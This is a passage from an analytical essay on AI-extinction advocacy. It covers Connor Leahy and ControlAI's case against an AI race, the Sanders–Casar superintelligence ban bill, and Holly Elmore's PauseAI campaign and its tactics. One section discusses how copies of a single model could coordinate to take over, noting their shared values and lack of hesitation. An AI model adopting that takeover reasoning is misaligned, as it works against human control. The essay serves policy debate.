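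The usual objection to stopping is that China would build AGI first. Leahy disagrees with the many people who see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. He says that if China builds AGI, everyone dies, and if the United States races too, everyone dies slightly sooner.

His reply depends heavily on the conditional estimate. As an illustration (the model is not Leahy's), suppose China will race regardless and the United States would win if it raced. Let *D* be the probability of extinction if only China races, and let racing raise it by *δ*. Count extinction as 0, survival under American control as 1 and survival under Chinese control as *v*. An American government with these values would gain by racing only if

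*δ* < (1 − *D*)(1 − *v*).

If *v* is 0.8 and *D* is 50%, racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than ten percentage points to the risk. If *D* is 95%, the limit is one point, and at 100% there is nothing to gain by racing, as Leahy says. So his answer should convince people who think superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, but someone with a *D* of 20% could reasonably reject it.

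Leahy also compares the race to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Critics warned that the Soviet Union might attack before the shield was ready, and Carl Sagan argued that even a successful first strike would cause a nuclear winter that ruined the attacker too. Sagan had a physical theory to support his warning, but Leahy himself says there is no comparable science of intelligence, which makes it harder to persuade a government that victory would be worthless.

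Trump was not persuaded. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This is close to the belief that *The Compendium* blames for the race. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a later paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, including Alfour and Miotti, calls it the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority.

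### The tobacco comparison

Leahy accuses AI companies of copying the tobacco industry. He says they spread doubt, call for more studies and offer voluntary commitments to gain time instead of answering their critics. His main example is Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superintelligence might threaten humanity's survival. According to Leahy, a senator later read this out at a hearing, assuming it referred to jobs, and Altman didn't correct the mistake. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects similarly contrasting statements. Altman once said that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us", and later that AGI would change the world less than people think.

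The comparison with the tobacco industry works better for delay than for denial. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts that cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Several AI executives have instead volunteered that their product might kill everyone.

Some also ask for regulation, which Leahy said no corporation really wants. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes two proposals from July 2026. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis suggested a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its reviews might be voluntary at first, which is close to what Leahy predicted. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, which is harder to dismiss as stalling, but a company could still build superintelligence if its system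 passed.

### Armies, copies and zoos

Early readers of *The Compendium* disputed its claim that the more powerful always control the less powerful. One pointed out that most armies could overthrow their governments and don't, and that a small man can drive an enormous truck, so people might be able to steer a powerful AI too. Another reader replied that a coup takes coordination, and that if a general in the United States ordered one, his subordinates would probably report him to the military police.

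That reply raised a further doubt about the takeover story. If the need to coordinate stops generals, it might also stop AI systems. A billion copies of one model would have to organise, avoid detection and hold on to power afterwards, and people who speak of "the AI" taking over tend to skip these problems. But copies of a model start with nearly identical internal numbers, so they probably have similar values, and a single update can change all of them at once. Soldiers hesitate to join a coup partly because they can't know what other soldiers will do, and copies would have much less reason to hesitate. This is a good answer for copies of one model, but it doesn't show that rival models from different companies would cooperate.

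The reader who raised the coordination problem expected AI systems to gain wealth and influence lawfully, which he thought more likely than a coup. Human influence might decline a great deal, but he hoped people might keep up by enhancing their own minds. If they could not, his peaceful scenario could still end in a permanent loss of control.

One objection to the comparison with extinct species was that as people became more capable, they also created nature reserves and began trying to bring back the mammoth, so greater intelligence might bring greater concern for weaker creatures. Other readers complained that *The Compendium* never explains in detail why a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. Leahy and his co-authors acknowledged that several readers had raised this and said they were working on it. The gap is serious because power alone doesn't lead to extinction. *The Compendium*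 also needs something like MIRI's argument that training produces goals nobody chose.

### Where Leahy parts from MIRI

Leahy and MIRI largely agree on the technical problem. *The Compendium* says that living safely with superintelligence would take "Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs" and billions or trillions of dollars, and that there is probably not enough time. They differ more in emphasis. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case in five key points, of which four are about superintelligence itself and the fifth is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Leahy spends much more time on who is racing and who helps them, because he doesn't expect a race to produce any safety.

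He is also quicker to name opponents among people who say they share his fears. He says policymakers in Washington hear from safety advocates that AI could kill everyone, ask whether they should ban it, and are baffled to be told no. He blames an alliance that he says claims to speak for AI safety but wants to build AGI. It includes Anthropic, the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and Open Philanthropy (a large funder close to that movement). He also accuses Anthropic and Open Philanthropy of deceiving the US government into racing China.

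Leahy says he wants to "drive a wedge" between people who would build AGI carefully and people who would not build it, since many of them wrongly think they are allies. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* makes much the same distinction. People in both camps, including Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, but a 2025 statement on superintelligence divided the camps.

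The disagreement is real but isn't evidence of deceit, and *The Compendium* was careless with at least one piece of its evidence. It accused Anthropic of breaking its word by releasing a leading model after saying it did not want to speed up AI progress. A reader looked up the full passage and found that Anthropic was explaining why it seldom published its research methods. In the same passage, Anthropic said it had held back its first Claude model in 2022 and released it once competitors had narrowed the gap.

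Leahy also differs from Yampolskiy over whether anyone should ever build AGI. He opposes any private company building it in the foreseeable future, but he says of the final decision, "I think I shouldn't get to choose." He thinks humanity should make that decision democratically, and that making it for everyone else is close to evil. He doesn't explain how humanity would hold such a vote. If AGI is as dangerous as he believes, a majority that voted to build it would also be risking the lives of everyone who voted against it.

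### ControlAI and the Sanders–Casar bill

One friendly reader thought *The Compendium*'s remedies were too small. He wrote that *The Compendium* called AI the most important issue in the world and then advised people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. One author replied that they had written it for newcomers, and that they had cut a closing section on how such efforts would add up to preventing extinction because they couldn't make it clear enough in time.

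ControlAI's answer is more ambitious. It wants a global prohibition on superintelligence that covers companies, governments and everyone else. Its US branch, which Leahy leads, says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. ControlAI does not say how many of the 100 were members, and neither figure shows whether anyone changed their mind. In the August 2026 interview that Ashby summarises, Leahy compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons but called it "an adversary", not a weapon or a tool, arguing that it would destroy whichever country built it.

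A ban has since reached Congress. On 3 September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The two unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would

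- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence,
- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules,
- require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, and
- direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers more than its name suggests. It includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That describes AGI, which some industry leaders said that month was already arriving. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans. Casar said it would not pause all AI, but read literally, it might outlaw some systems that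 companies already sell.

The bill's supporters included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and there appear to have been no reports of a hearing or vote since.

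### The charge that extinction talk is marketing

AlgorithmWatch calls existential risk the AI industry's most successful strategy. On this view, a company that warns of godlike machines is also advertising how powerful its product is. This is a weak charge against Leahy's motives, because he wants governments to outlaw what the leading AI companies are trying to build. Not all AI executives give such warnings, either. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

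But sincere warnings can help the industry. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up AI development. Leahy's history of the race partly supports this. He says idealists who took superintelligence seriously started the leading companies and then helped convince big tech that AGI was near. Every speech about how powerful superintelligence could be, including his, could make another investor or general want to have it first. This is a reason to warn people carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

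His support for a ban also doesn't answer critics who worry mainly about the AI that companies already sell. ControlAI says it does not support policies that don't address the extinction risk, and gives moratoriums on AI data centres as an example.

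## How to stop the race: Holly Elmore and the pause movement

Holly Elmore also wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, but she doesn't think competition between them is the main problem. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said a company with no rivals would still have plenty of incentive to rush. She is therefore wary of proposals to merge all advanced AI research into one international project.

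Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and came to AI risk through effective altruism. When she asked people in that movement why they didn't warn the public, they said that the danger sounded too strange and that researchers should fix it themselves. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. YouGov then found that 58–61% of American adults supported one, depending on the wording, though a replication put support at 51%. Elmore concluded that the public was ready to listen and founded PauseAI US.

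### A case that doesn't need 95%

Elmore's p(doom) isn't widely quoted, but she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (mid-2026) that it was "probably 50 to 60% now" and used to be lower. She gave no time frame and said she doesn't really think in such terms. She also put 15–20% on humanity getting lucky. If both figures are part of the same estimate, that leaves a 20–35% chance of surviving some other way, presumably because people act in time.

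Elmore argues for a pause by putting the burden of proof on developers. They are imposing a risk on everyone, so they should have to show that it is acceptably small. They haven't, so governments should stop them by treaty until they do. She thinks that risks people take on behalf of others should be quite low, and that a few executives have no right to take this one for the whole world. She would feel very differently if all of humanity voted to go ahead, though she expects she would still campaign against it. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* (2024), she says that building something very powerful without knowing how to control it is bad enough, even if it doesn't lead to extinction.

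The case for a pause doesn't require a p(doom) as high as MIRI's. If, for illustration, a pause cut the risk of extinction by a quarter, it would lower a 95% risk by about 24 percentage points and a 20% risk by five. Five points is still about 400 million lives in expectation.

The lower estimate leaves less room for side effects. If the pause itself added six percentage points of risk, perhaps through a war over enforcement, it would still be well worth having if the estimate were 95% but would do more harm than good if it were 20%. So Elmore doesn't need MIRI's number, but the lower the estimate, the better her answers to the practical objections need to be.

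Critics also dispute whether AI developers should bear the burden of proving safety. Societies have usually let new products onto the market and restricted them once the harm was clear, as with asbestos and leaded petrol. Until 1938, American law did not require proof that new drugs were safe. Defenders of a pause reply that bridges, electronics and children's toys now have to meet safety standards. A more awkward problem is that nobody knows what would prove a superintelligence safe, so requiring proof may amount to a ban.

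Elmore largely accepts this. She says campaigners don't owe the companies a list of conditions for restarting. She can imagine changing her mind if researchers could predict what a model would do from its internal numbers, but not merely because they had spent a certain amount of money. She would give the research a century if necessary, and thinks it might show that no safe method exists. That puts her between Bensinger, who expects enough research to succeed, and Yampolskiy, who is sure it can't.

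### What would stop, and who would check

*Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, describes PauseAI US's aim as an international treaty. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft of such an agreement.

| | PauseAI US, as Elmore describes it | MIRI researchers' draft |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of new frontier models, the most capable general systems, which cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars; safety research continues | Training above set limits on computation, and research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify |
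| Who verifies | An international body supported by member states, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the model | A coalition led by the United States and China, which would track AI chips and check what they are doing |
| When it ends | When representative oversight exists and development can continue safely | When development can go ahead without the risk of catastrophe |

Elmore and MIRI's researchers have much the same goal, but the researchers go into far more detail about how to reach it. Elmore deliberately leaves the mechanism open because she thinks campaigners should say what outcome they want and let legislators work out the rest. Her usual example is limits on chips, since few companies can make the most advanced ones, but she would also welcome a licensing system that only slowed development.

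Elmore's basic demand doesn't cover general software research, which is a weakness because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. A limit on computing power therefore becomes less effective each year. She recognises the problem and says that a treaty might have to monitor algorithms too. MIRI's draft restricts the research itself.

Elmore's condition for ending the pause is partly political. She told Shapira that she doesn't see a way to solve alignment without starting with governance, because any AI able to do a great deal of good could also do a great deal of harm. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still not meet her condition if it obeyed only the company that built it.

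### Stockpiles, China and safety research

Elmore considers "overhang" the most serious technical objection to a pause. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while training is on hold, so the first new model afterwards would be a sudden leap that nobody was prepared for. She replies that the improvement would slow too, because chipmakers would lose their biggest customers, investors would lose interest and engineers would find other jobs. She also cites an AI Impacts report that looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none.

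To see how much this could matter, suppose that available computing power normally doubles every year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. (These figures are only an illustration.) After a five-year pause with no slowdown, developers could train with

(2 × 3)^5 ≈ 7,800

times as much effective computing power as before. If the pause cut the yearly factors to 1.2 and 1.5, the increase would be

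(1.2 × 1.5)^5 ≈ 19

times. Elmore's reply could therefore shrink the leap enormously without removing it.

She may also be too optimistic that demand for chips would fall during a pause. In 2024 she argued that there were only so many Pixar films to make with them. But AI companies would still need chips to run the models they have already sold. A better answer is for regulators to raise the permitted size of training runs in scheduled steps when the pause ends, an option Elmore has mentioned herself. This would work only if governments could still enforce limits after the pause.

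On China, Elmore asks why someone would start building a bomb that might blow up just because their neighbour was building one. She thinks the United States should pause first because it is ahead, and that even a one-sided pause would buy time. Like Leahy's version of the argument, this is much less convincing to someone with a low p(doom).

A treaty that bound both countries would avoid this problem. Elmore's interviewer on The Inside View noted that China was the only country to mention a pause at a United Nations meeting on AI safety, but added that a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want everyone to stop. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a deal that would let the two countries pause together if the risks became too high. He also wants to hold back Chinese AI with export controls on chips,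 which LawAI argues makes a deal harder to reach.

Many safety researchers object to a pause because they say they need advanced models to study. Elmore, who says she is no expert on this, finds it suspicious that the favoured research method also makes billions of dollars for the companies that use it. She adds that people don't clear a minefield by stepping forward to see what happens. If building a system is the only way to learn whether it is dangerous, that may be a reason not to build it.

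Researchers could still study today's models during a pause, which answers part of the objection. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that success with weak AI proves little about much stronger AI, experiments on today's models will not be enough, however long the pause lasts, and researchers will need a much better theory. Elmore thinks theoretical work has had too little money and attention for anyone to know how far it could go.

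Others would accept a pause but delay it until just before AI becomes dangerous, to learn as much as possible first. Elmore calls this unrealistic, because nobody knows where the danger begins and governments act slowly. She also wants a safety margin, so that a group that secretly broke the pause would not reach superintelligence on its first attempt.

Shapira pressed Elmore on timing after the White House restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable soon after its release in 2026. He thought the companies had gambled recklessly but won, since the AI of early 2026 was far more useful to him than that of 2022, and he asked why anyone should give up those gains. Elmore answered that surviving many rounds of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe, and that society will learn to turn back only by practising. She also welcomed the restriction as proof that a government can stop an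 AI company when it wants to.

### Protest and public shaming

Elmore began with protests because she thought calm experts were sending the wrong signal. She reasoned that if AI might kill everyone, people would expect to see someone protesting in the street. About 25 people came to her first protest, outside Meta's office in San Francisco, and it attracted more journalists than she could easily handle. She admits it is hard to tell what such events achieve beyond publicity.

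Elmore rules out violence and disruption for her own group. In online comments, she says she removed people from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. But she thinks more radical groups can be useful. When she was a young vegetarian, people told her she was fine as long as she wasn't like PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative stunts. She believes PETA had changed what they considered moderate. By mid-2026 she had moved to Washington, where PauseAI US focuses on connecting voters with their representatives.

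Her most disputed tactic is to condemn individuals. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In a long essay about his reasons, he said the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout". She told Shapira that he had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that readers congratulated him for being so thoughtful.

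Elmore has a practical reason for this harshness. AI companies offer interesting work, high pay and admiration, and she thinks some people would turn the jobs down if they weren't admired for taking them. She also believes that trying to influence a company from within "doesn't work", because employees gradually adopt its point of view. Her main evidence is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a set of promises about the conditions under which it would hold back. Evan Hubinger, who helped write the first version, had argued to her that such promises were the best way to make AI safe. By her account, Anthropic has since abandoned two versions, and Hubinger still works there.

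Safety-minded employees would answer that the company will build its models with or without them, and that their replacements would probably care less about safety. The events of September 2026 partly support this argument. Coxon's warning carried so much weight partly because Hubinger and other current employees confirmed it, which they could not have done if they had never joined. But Coxon had just resigned, and the public confirmation came years after Anthropic began building powerful models.

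Leahy says that the most worried people already avoid AI companies, and shaming could also make this problem worse. If Elmore's campaign deterred only the worried, it would make the companies less cautious without slowing them down. To work, it would have to deprive them of enough talent to slow their progress or embarrass them into changing course.

Shapira objects mainly to Elmore's claims about people's motives. She has said, for example, that a policy expert joined OpenAI because he couldn't get a job at Anthropic, though she did not know this. Shapira thinks such guesses will sometimes be wrong, and that they distract people from her better argument that the work itself is harmful. Elmore replies that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. Shapira would prefer recruits to set conditions, such as the right to say publicly that they work at Anthropic and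 that somebody should stop it.

### The break with Yudkowsky

Elmore and MIRI now want much the same treaty. She held launch events for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about four American cities and says people still join PauseAI because they read the book. But she says MIRI never supported her group in return. When she sent MIRI an open letter to approve, she says, MIRI might take two months to object to a word, long after she had published the letter.

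Elmore says her relationship with Yudkowsky ended after a long conversation about her attacks on AI company employees. He compared the attacks to executing prisoners of war and said he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. She answered that she was only making people feel ashamed of something they were in fact doing. This is her account of a private conversation, but it suggests that people can agree about the danger and the treaty and still disagree about how to treat opponents.

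Elmore and Yudkowsky also have different audiences in mind. Elmore says Yudkowsky prefers the company of "smart nerds" and is uncomfortable with populism, while she wants a mass movement that includes people worried about jobs or the power of technology companies. Her approach makes it easier to find allies, but some of them may be satisfied with a law that protects jobs and leaves superintelligence legal.

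Elmore doesn't regard a high p(doom) as proof that someone is on her side because, she points out, the heads of AI companies have had high estimates too. She has criticised Zvi Mowshowitz, whose estimate is about 70%, for writing so enthusiastically about Anthropic's models that readers may not take his warnings seriously. Shapira defends Mowshowitz as a careful analyst who tells a large audience plainly that AI could kill them. Both may be right, since readers can learn about the danger from him and still come away thinking they needn't change what they do.

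### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, under a name taken from the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Elmore said he had gone there to talk about pausing AI once or twice, but she didn't remember how many comments he had made. She said he had never completed the steps to become a member, and that a moderator had warned him about one remark. She also said the server belonged to PauseAI's global organisation, which is separate from hers.

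According to Elmore, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises alarm about AI, blamed PauseAI's rhetoric almost at once. Shapira's show Doom Debates held an emergency debate on whether advocates such as Yudkowsky were "calling for violence". Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. He was describing a state enforcing a treaty, which is very different from a private attack, but his proposal helps explain why critics made the connection.

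PauseAI condemned the attack and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for" in a statement quoted by Transformer. Elmore argued that if warning people about AI makes a speaker responsible for what a stranger does, then falsely accusing her of inspiring an attack could make the accuser responsible for violence against her. She said she had received some frightening comments.

Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone might well conclude that violence is justified. Campaigners therefore have good reason to be careful, but the risk of violence doesn't make the warnings false. Violence would also be a poor way to act on them, because a company can replace its chief executive and an attack would alienate the voters and governments that a treaty depends on.

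Elmore's rhetoric is most open to criticism when she talks about punishment. In her essay *Holly's basilisk*, she asks AI developers to imagine a future in which the world has paused AI and puts them on trial, as the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg for crimes that no law had defined at the time. Shapira said he would never accuse her of favouring vigilante justice, but he was uneasy about telling people to expect a reckoning and thought new laws should punish only future conduct. She replied that she meant an international court, and that developers who helped to make AI safe might avoid prison. The threat could still backfire, because developers who expected a pause to lead to their prosecution would have another reason to fight it.
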